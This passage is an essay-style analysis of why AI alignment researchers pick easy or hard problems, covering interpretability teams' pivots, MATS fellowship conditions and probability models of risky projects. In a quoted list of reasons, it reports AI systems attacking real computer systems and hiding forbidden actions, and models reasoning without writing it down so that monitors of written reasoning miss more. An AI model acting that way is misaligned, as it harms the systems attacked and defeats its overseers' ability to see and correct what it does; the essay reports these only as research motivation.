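The commenter who defended tractability pointed out that dozens of people with doctorates in physics and machine learning already work on alignment, and that the typical participant in the MATS training programme is now a physics PhD or a technical professional. If Wentworth is right that most of the field is still streetlighting, skill has not been enough to prevent it. The commenter blames incentives, and would pay researchers more when their results are hard to publish or explain. The objection is not decisive, because the most skilled people may still be a minority and selection would remove some of them too.

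Another commenter thinks that turning away is much less common than not considering what it would take for very capable AI to go well. They have met extremely able people who were probably good at hard problems but hadn't thought much about which solutions would help. A conversation about why they chose their problem would help such people more than courage or a longer grant. Alon's complaint that scientists assume hard problems are good ones also applies, because a researcher can avoid easy problems and still work on something that doesn't matter.

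In a separate LessWrong discussion, people tried to explain why so many alignment researchers choose interpretability. One participant thought they choose it because it offers well-scoped projects, quick feedback and a real chance of progress, while most directions that could help with far more capable systems offer none of these and are miserable to work on. The same person often argues that more people should work on those directions anyway. Others noted that interpretability is easier to explain to an academic and teaches skills valued in well-paid machine learning jobs. One participant wondered whether people instead choose interpretability because they already like machine learning.

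All of these explanations could apply to the same person. A newcomer who enjoys programming, wants to see results quickly and might need an ordinary job in two years has three reasons to choose interpretability, and the field's popularity doesn't show which one matters most.

The clearest example of career pressure is a comment by a researcher who thinks almost all junior alignment researchers focus on producing papers for too long. They still think one good paper is very useful, because it shows that its author can do the work and helps with applications for other opportunities. After that, they would prefer people to spend more time learning, since hard problems require deeper understanding. The researcher had stopped pursuing papers about six months earlier and was much happier, but said they would have stopped sooner if short grants had not required visible progress. This is only one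 person's account, but it describes someone who changed how they worked as the pressure eased, which neither of Wentworth's explanations predicts.

### Experienced teams that moved towards nearer goals

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have recently moved toward nearer and more tractable goals. If early-career pressure were the main reason for choosing such goals, experienced researchers with secure funding, like those on these teams, should be the least likely to choose them.

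Both teams had hoped to reverse-engineer AI models by splitting them into parts that people can understand and explaining how those parts produce the models' behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year. The team would instead try to solve problems that suit its skills and directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and would measure its progress with experiments. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda says he was influenced by Anthropic's interpretability research into whether a model knew it was being tested. Researchers can investigate this kind of question about a particular model's behaviour without a full account of how the model works.

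Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has focused more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also continuing basic science and starting new work that describes how models think at different levels of detail.

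Lindsey gives several reasons for the shift:

- Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why.
- Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems in this way, so people who read only a model's written reasoning may miss more of what it is doing.
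- A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

Tractability and new evidence about which problems are urgent both seem to have influenced this decision. Early-career pressure does not explain it. A well-funded team at a leading AI company does not need a quick paper to get its next contract, though some junior members may want one. Carol's story does not explain it either, because the team had worked on the ambitious version for years before it changed direction.

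Other kinds of pressure may still have mattered. Anthropic has to monitor the models it sells and explain their misbehaviour to the public, so it has reasons to value work that produces useful results soon. This resembles Wentworth's story about companies that choose convenient ideas. Readers can't tell from a team's published reasons how much the company's needs influenced the team, since it might have given the same reasons without that influence.

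Even a researcher with a permanent job may have reason to choose an easier problem, because the solution to a harder one might come too late to be useful. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that fully understanding AI models would be worth 100 units and has a 20% chance of success after eight years of work, while better monitoring would be worth 12 units and has a 90% chance of success within 18 months. Full understanding has the higher expected value, 20 units against 10.8. But if a result in eight years has only a 50% chance of coming in time to be useful, its expected value falls to 10, and monitoring becomes the better choice.

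In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the outlook for fully understanding neural networks is far better than the field had feared. Many researchers, including Cammarata, had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and so had trained a second model to untangle them. Part of the evidence for this belief came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer contained almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data, make 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. On this view, researchers can pursue an ambitious goal and still get quick feedback, because they can study networks directly with fast experiments.

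Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and so has some stake in the answer. He presents the essay's conclusion as a working hypothesis. If it is right, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic may have moved away from full understanding just as it was becoming tractable, in which case they misjudged the odds rather than acted out of timidity. If it is wrong, a newcomer who follows Cammarata may spend years learning that full understanding is not tractable, as the larger teams already suspected.

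A similar disagreement appears in the replies to *What just happened*, Richard Ngo's retrospective on AI alignment. Ngo writes that most alignment research no longer even aims for the kind of progress that comes from new scientific concepts. One reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those in physics, so any such theory would have to make wildly unrealistic assumptions. The reply was that motion and life might have seemed just as complicated before Newton and Darwin. It is hard for researchers working on a subject to tell whether it is inherently messy or just not understood yet.

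Another reader had joined the field of agent foundations early, where researchers look for a mathematical theory of agents and their goals. They said the field has little connection to the AI systems companies are now building, and that they work on it because they love the mathematics. People may also choose abstract, difficult problems out of personal taste, so a researcher who works on them is not necessarily putting importance above convenience.

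### What would separate the explanations

A survey of current alignment researchers could not distinguish between Wentworth's two explanations. For example, 100 newcomers might enter the field, half working on hard problems and half on easy ones. A year later, 60 might remain, 12 on hard problems and 48 on easy ones.

Selection alone could produce these numbers if nobody switched problems and 38 people on hard problems left the field, along with 2 on easy ones. Turning away could also produce them. If 30 people switched from hard problems to easy ones in the first few weeks, 20 would be working on hard problems and 80 on easy ones. If 40% of each group later left for unrelated reasons, 12 and 48 would remain.

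If selection explains why 48 people ended up with easy problems, all of them started on easy problems, but if turning away explains it, about 18 of them started on hard ones. A training programme could find out which happened by recording each newcomer's problem every week and following up those who leave. Weekly records would miss someone like Carol, who turns away within seconds, so participants would also need to note the questions they considered and dropped.

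The same records could help test how much career pressure and sound judgement each explain why researchers choose easy problems, especially if a funder guaranteed several years of support to some newcomers chosen at random.

| Main explanation | What usually happens to people who start on hard problems | Likely effect of guaranteed support |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | They leave the field after producing little | Keeps those who would have lost their funding |
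| Turning away | They switch almost at once, before exploring the problem | Small |
| Career pressure | They switch as an application or deadline approaches | Fewer people switch |
| Sound judgement of tractability | They switch after learning why their approaches fail | Small, unless they mainly lacked time |

Some newcomers do the opposite of what Carol does. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes starting with a theory of how circuits, the working parts of a neural network, might compete to survive training. The writer then decided that the theory took for granted the most confusing question, what counts as a circuit, and turned to that question instead. They wrote the essay during the Iliad Fellowship, where they have a mentor and one collaborator. This fits Wentworth's view that people need a community that encourages work on hard questions,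 although people who dislike such questions presumably don't apply to the fellowship.

It would still be hard to tell whether a newcomer had turned away from a hard problem or judged it soundly, because someone who drops a problem after a week may have understood it quickly. A programme could pay a randomly chosen half of the newcomers who want to drop a hard problem to continue for another three months. Researchers from both sides of the dispute would then judge the results without knowing who wrote them. If many of those who continued found a promising approach, newcomers have been leaving too early. If hardly any did, leaving was probably sensible for people with their skills, and Wentworth's case would depend on recruiting people with different skills.

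## Career conditions for people entering alignment research

A doctoral student may have four years of funding to work on an open question. Many people enter alignment research through a fellowship of about three months, and their mentor has usually chosen the general topic before they arrive.

MATS, one of the largest of these programmes, ran for 12 weeks in the summer of 2026. It offered each fellow a mentor, a research manager, free housing, a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget (MATS, 2026). The cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The autumn programme lasted ten weeks (MATS, 2026). Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, and over 40% of its first cohort joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*.

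### Getting in

About 120 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 received offers, or 5%, according to an unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at many fellowships below 3%, based on its author's unpublished research. Applying also takes time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that its author spent 22 hours on a MATS application and did not get an offer.

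Earlier publications seem to help researchers publish later. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records were the strongest single predictor of whether fellows in two recent cohorts went on to publish. A safe paper may therefore be useful even before a first fellowship.

Applications are a poor guide to how fellows perform, though. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that they explained between 8% and 34% of the variance in mentors' ratings across three cohorts. They may be better at separating strong applicants from weak ones, since the weakest were not accepted and so were never rated. But someone who narrowly misses a place has little reason to think they would have done badly.

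### Who chooses the topic

MATS divides its programme into streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants rank the streams, and mentors rank the applicants. Some fellows propose a project when they apply, and others agree on one with their mentor after they get in. Either way, they usually choose a project within an agenda that somebody else has set.

The range of agendas is also limited. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and other leaders rates prospective mentors. The programme then running was about 27% evaluations (tests of what AI systems can and will do), 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, and 12% a category that includes agent foundations.

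Applicants choose their streams, but the mix of topics among fellows partly reflects what the committee and the mentors think is worth doing. A fellow who joins an evaluations stream may therefore never have been offered a hard problem, which complicates Wentworth's argument that newcomers turn away from hard problems.

A beginner may do best with a mentor who offers an easy project. *Picking Mentors for Research Programmes* considers it a good sign when a mentor suggests easy projects that teach something useful, and Alon recommends much the same for new doctoral students. Short projects can also produce surprising results. In one that Anthropic describes, fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, provided that both had started from the same base model. Anthropic chose this example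 to advertise its fellowship, so it doesn't show how often short projects turn out this well.

There seems to be no survey of how alignment researchers choose their topics. The closest surveys cover whether the field is working on the right topics. In May 2024, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reported answers from about 125 alignment researchers, who generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment. AE Studio, which works on neglected approaches itself, concluded that the field should pursue more of them. But the same answers could mean that existing approaches need more people or more time. Kidd doubts the sample was representative. He agrees the field needs more ideas, but he would not advise a strong experimenter to leave an established agenda to look for a new one.

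*Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI safety and security research. The most promising included tests for dangerous capabilities and better oversight of AI agents. Newcomers can often get measurable results in these areas, so a safe topic can also be one that experts consider important. But this kind of survey can't show whether the field neglects important problems that nobody knows how to approach, because they would presumably score badly on tractability.

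### After the fellowship

At the end of the 12 weeks, MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 75% of them continue. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's work, which in the past has consisted of a research plan and a poster. Fellows therefore need to show promise within three months but don't need a finished paper.

Papers tend to come later. In MATS's records, 12 of 87 fellows had a publication in a cohort with about six months to publish, compared with 26 of 42 in a cohort with about two years. So did 31 of 33 in another group, apparently people from the older cohort who stayed for the extension. The extra time probably helped them, but mentors chose whom to endorse for the extension, so selection could explain part of the difference.

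Kidd warns that attending MATS often isn't enough to get people hired if they leave without a strong piece of work. MATS reports that at the end of its winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of participants still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment.

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. Some may not have an employer, since Kidd said an earlier figure of 80% included independent researchers living on grants. In a survey by MATS (2024), 49% of 72 alumni had a job or internship in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a rough analysis of LinkedIn profiles, found that most fellowship alumni who work in AI safety are at non-profits.

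There are few public figures on how long grants to individual researchers last, apart from the MATS extension, which runs for 6 to 12 months. If a one-year grant is typical, and the next application is due three months before the money runs out, a researcher has nine months to produce something before applying again. This was probably similar to the position of the junior researcher who would have stopped chasing papers sooner if short grants had not required visible progress.

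Competition may also be increasing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Kidd cites an estimate that the field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70%.

### What employers look for

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organisations had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they wanted to hire people who could already work alone. They trusted a reference from a researcher they knew more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Some complained that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

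Other surveys put more weight on visible work. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that leaders of AI safety organisations strongly advised job hunters to publish their work, including blog posts and small projects. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes demand for people with a strong track record, which could be a few impressive projects. These findings are compatible with an emphasis on references if public work gets a newcomer noticed and a reference then decides who gets the job. In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, 30 credited the programme with strengthening their CV, 21 with a mentor's reference, and 32 with better research or technical skills.

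Because references matter in hiring, they could make it safer for new alignment researchers to take risks. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, scientists play safe because the community sees their results but not their effort. A mentor who meets a fellow regularly sees both, and can tell an employer that the fellow designed a good test of a bold idea that turned out to be wrong. This helps only if employers trust the mentor and the mentor cares about more than results.

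Most technical employers currently want people who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. A majority of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. For now, Kidd says that very few organisations want to hire "ideas guys", and that people who are good at starting new agendas often lead organisations already. The alignment researcher Dan Braun wishes that the typical AI safety researcher chose much more ambitious problems, and blames job and funding incentives (*Dan Braun's Shortform*).

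### A three-month gamble

Suppose, using invented numbers, a safe project has a 90% chance of giving a fellow something to show after three months, and a hard one has a 15% chance. A fellow whose next application is due at that point has an obvious reason to choose the safe project.

Someone with three years could make 12 attempts at hard problems. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

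1 − 0.85¹² ≈ 0.86

The chance that at least one of 12 hard projects succeeds is almost as high as the chance that a single safe project does. But 12 safe projects would produce 10.8 results on average and 12 hard ones only 1.8, so a hard result would need to be worth six times as much as a safe one for the two choices to be equally valuable. A researcher who chooses hard projects also has a 52% chance of having no results after the first year, and few newcomers could count on funding for the other two years.

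In this example, starting with one safe project would give the newcomer a 90% chance of an early result. It would only slightly lower the chance of succeeding on a hard problem, since 11 attempts would still have an 83% chance of at least one success.

The 86% depends heavily on the attempts being independent, which they probably aren't. A person who brings the same skills and assumptions to each problem may keep failing for the same reason. Suppose a quarter of newcomers have an approach that works 60% of the time, and the rest have one that never works. The average chance of success on the first attempt is still 15%, but the average chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is only 25%. On the other hand, people may learn from their failures. The table compares these possibilities.

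| Assumption | At least one success in 1 attempt | In 4 attempts (one year) | In 12 attempts (three years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 15% chance | 15% | 48% | 86% |
| A quarter of newcomers succeed 60% of the time, the rest never | 15% | 24% | 25% |
| A quarter of newcomers succeed 45% of the time, the rest 5% | 15% | 37% | 59% |
| Each attempt adds 3 percentage points to the chance of the next | 15% | 58% | 99% |

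Newcomers can't know at the start which row describes them, but they can learn something from failing. In the third row, someone who has failed four times has only about a 6% chance of succeeding on the next attempt and should probably try a different approach. Moving to an unrelated problem would make the attempts more independent, but it would waste some of what the person had learned.

A programme can bear the risk of hard projects more easily than a fellow can. If 120 fellows each took a hard project with a 15% chance of success, 18 would succeed on average. The programme's staff might be pleased with that outcome, but the other 102 or so fellows would be looking for work with no results to show employers. A programme's projects can also fail together, since several fellows may share a mentor whose research agenda is mistaken.

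### Two studies from August 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Many safe projects for beginners consist of picking a known fault, trying to reduce it and measuring it again. If agents can do this better than experienced people, the results are worth less, and a paper about them is weaker evidence of its author's ability. Such a project may still teach a beginner a lot, and somebody still has to decide which faults matter and how to measure them. The employers MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. They said senior engineers notice when AI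 has written badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it.

Agents could also make hard projects less risky. If they let a fellow make three attempts in three months instead of one, the chance of at least one success in the example would rise from 15% to 39%, again assuming the attempts are independent. A newcomer with good ideas would gain more from this than one whose main skill is running experiments.

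The other study, *TASTE* by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested how well AI models judge research proposals. On 92 pairs of safety proposals, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, while people agreed an estimated 77% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

People did much better than guessing but disagreed with the labels on nearly one pair in four. The labels are expert opinions too, so nobody knows how often they identify the proposal that would make AI safer. Funders whose judgement of ideas is this unreliable have a good reason to ask what applicants have already produced, which favours newcomers who have finished something over those with only a promising plan. Funders could partly compensate for their unreliable judgement by asking more people. Three judges who each matched the labels 77%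 of the time and made independent mistakes would match them 87% of the time by majority vote, though judges from the same small field probably share some mistakes.

*Beyond Algorithms* (Anastasio, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI for medical imaging. Reviewers can compare new algorithms on a benchmark, but they are less consistent when judging work that rethinks the research problem, so such work is riskier for junior researchers. This is an opinion piece, but the disagreement measured in *TASTE* makes the same problem plausible in alignment.

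### Differences from an academic career

A deadline encourages safe choices when it is short compared with the time a problem needs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that a publishable result in biology can take an entire six-year doctorate, while AI experiments are quick. A three-month fellowship may be long enough for several rounds of experiments on a current model. But faster experiments don't help much with a mathematical theory of agents, so short fellowships are likely to discourage theory more than experimental work.

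Alignment researchers outside universities have no equivalent of tenure. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants seemed to make only tenured professors more willing to take risks, so longer alignment grants might have little effect unless they also came with some prospect of a job.

However, many newcomers have a good alternative. Kidd estimates that a junior software engineer at a leading AI company earns around $350,000 a year. Someone who could get such a job has less to fear from a failed research project. But they have to keep their programming skills current, which is another reason to prefer experiments on AI models to theory.

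Academic scientists can usually apply to several public agencies, while alignment organisations depend heavily on a few wealthy private donors. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which it also funds. Such a donor can pay for unusual work without persuading a conventional review panel, and Kidd praises Coefficient Giving for backing many new ideas recently. But researchers who can't convince the main donors have few others to ask. Funders and researchers also often know each other socially, which makes it easier for a few ideas to dominate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of one kind of interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

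Researchers at AI companies face a different pressure to avoid some topics, even if their salaries are secure. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff were less willing to start projects if they expected the company to block publication.

Many people also join the field because they fear what advanced AI might do, and this may matter more to them than a career. That fear doesn't necessarily lead them to hard problems. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel there is no time to write papers. The same person might work on whatever could help soonest, which may well be a tractable problem. It is also hard to learn how strong these motives are by asking, because MATS mentors rate fellows on their commitment to the mission, which gives fellows a reason to sound committed.

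Findings about how people make choices in general seem the most likely to carry over from science to alignment. Students and actuaries both avoid unknown odds, and nobody can state the odds of solving a hard alignment problem. Alignment mentors may pass on their taste for risk, as doctoral supervisors seem to, although they have much less time to do it. Lukyanov's model, in which candidates below the hiring bar do better to gamble, also fits a field with few places. The pivot penalty probably applies to physicists and others who move into alignment, but it may be smaller in a young field where specialists have less of a head start.

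The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. The NIH's penalties for risk, including the larger ones for new investigators, come from panels that renew grants of three to five years, and no alignment funder is known to work quite this way. Foster and colleagues' break-even calculation is based on citations, but a fellow who needs a job may gain more from one mentor's good opinion than from many citations.
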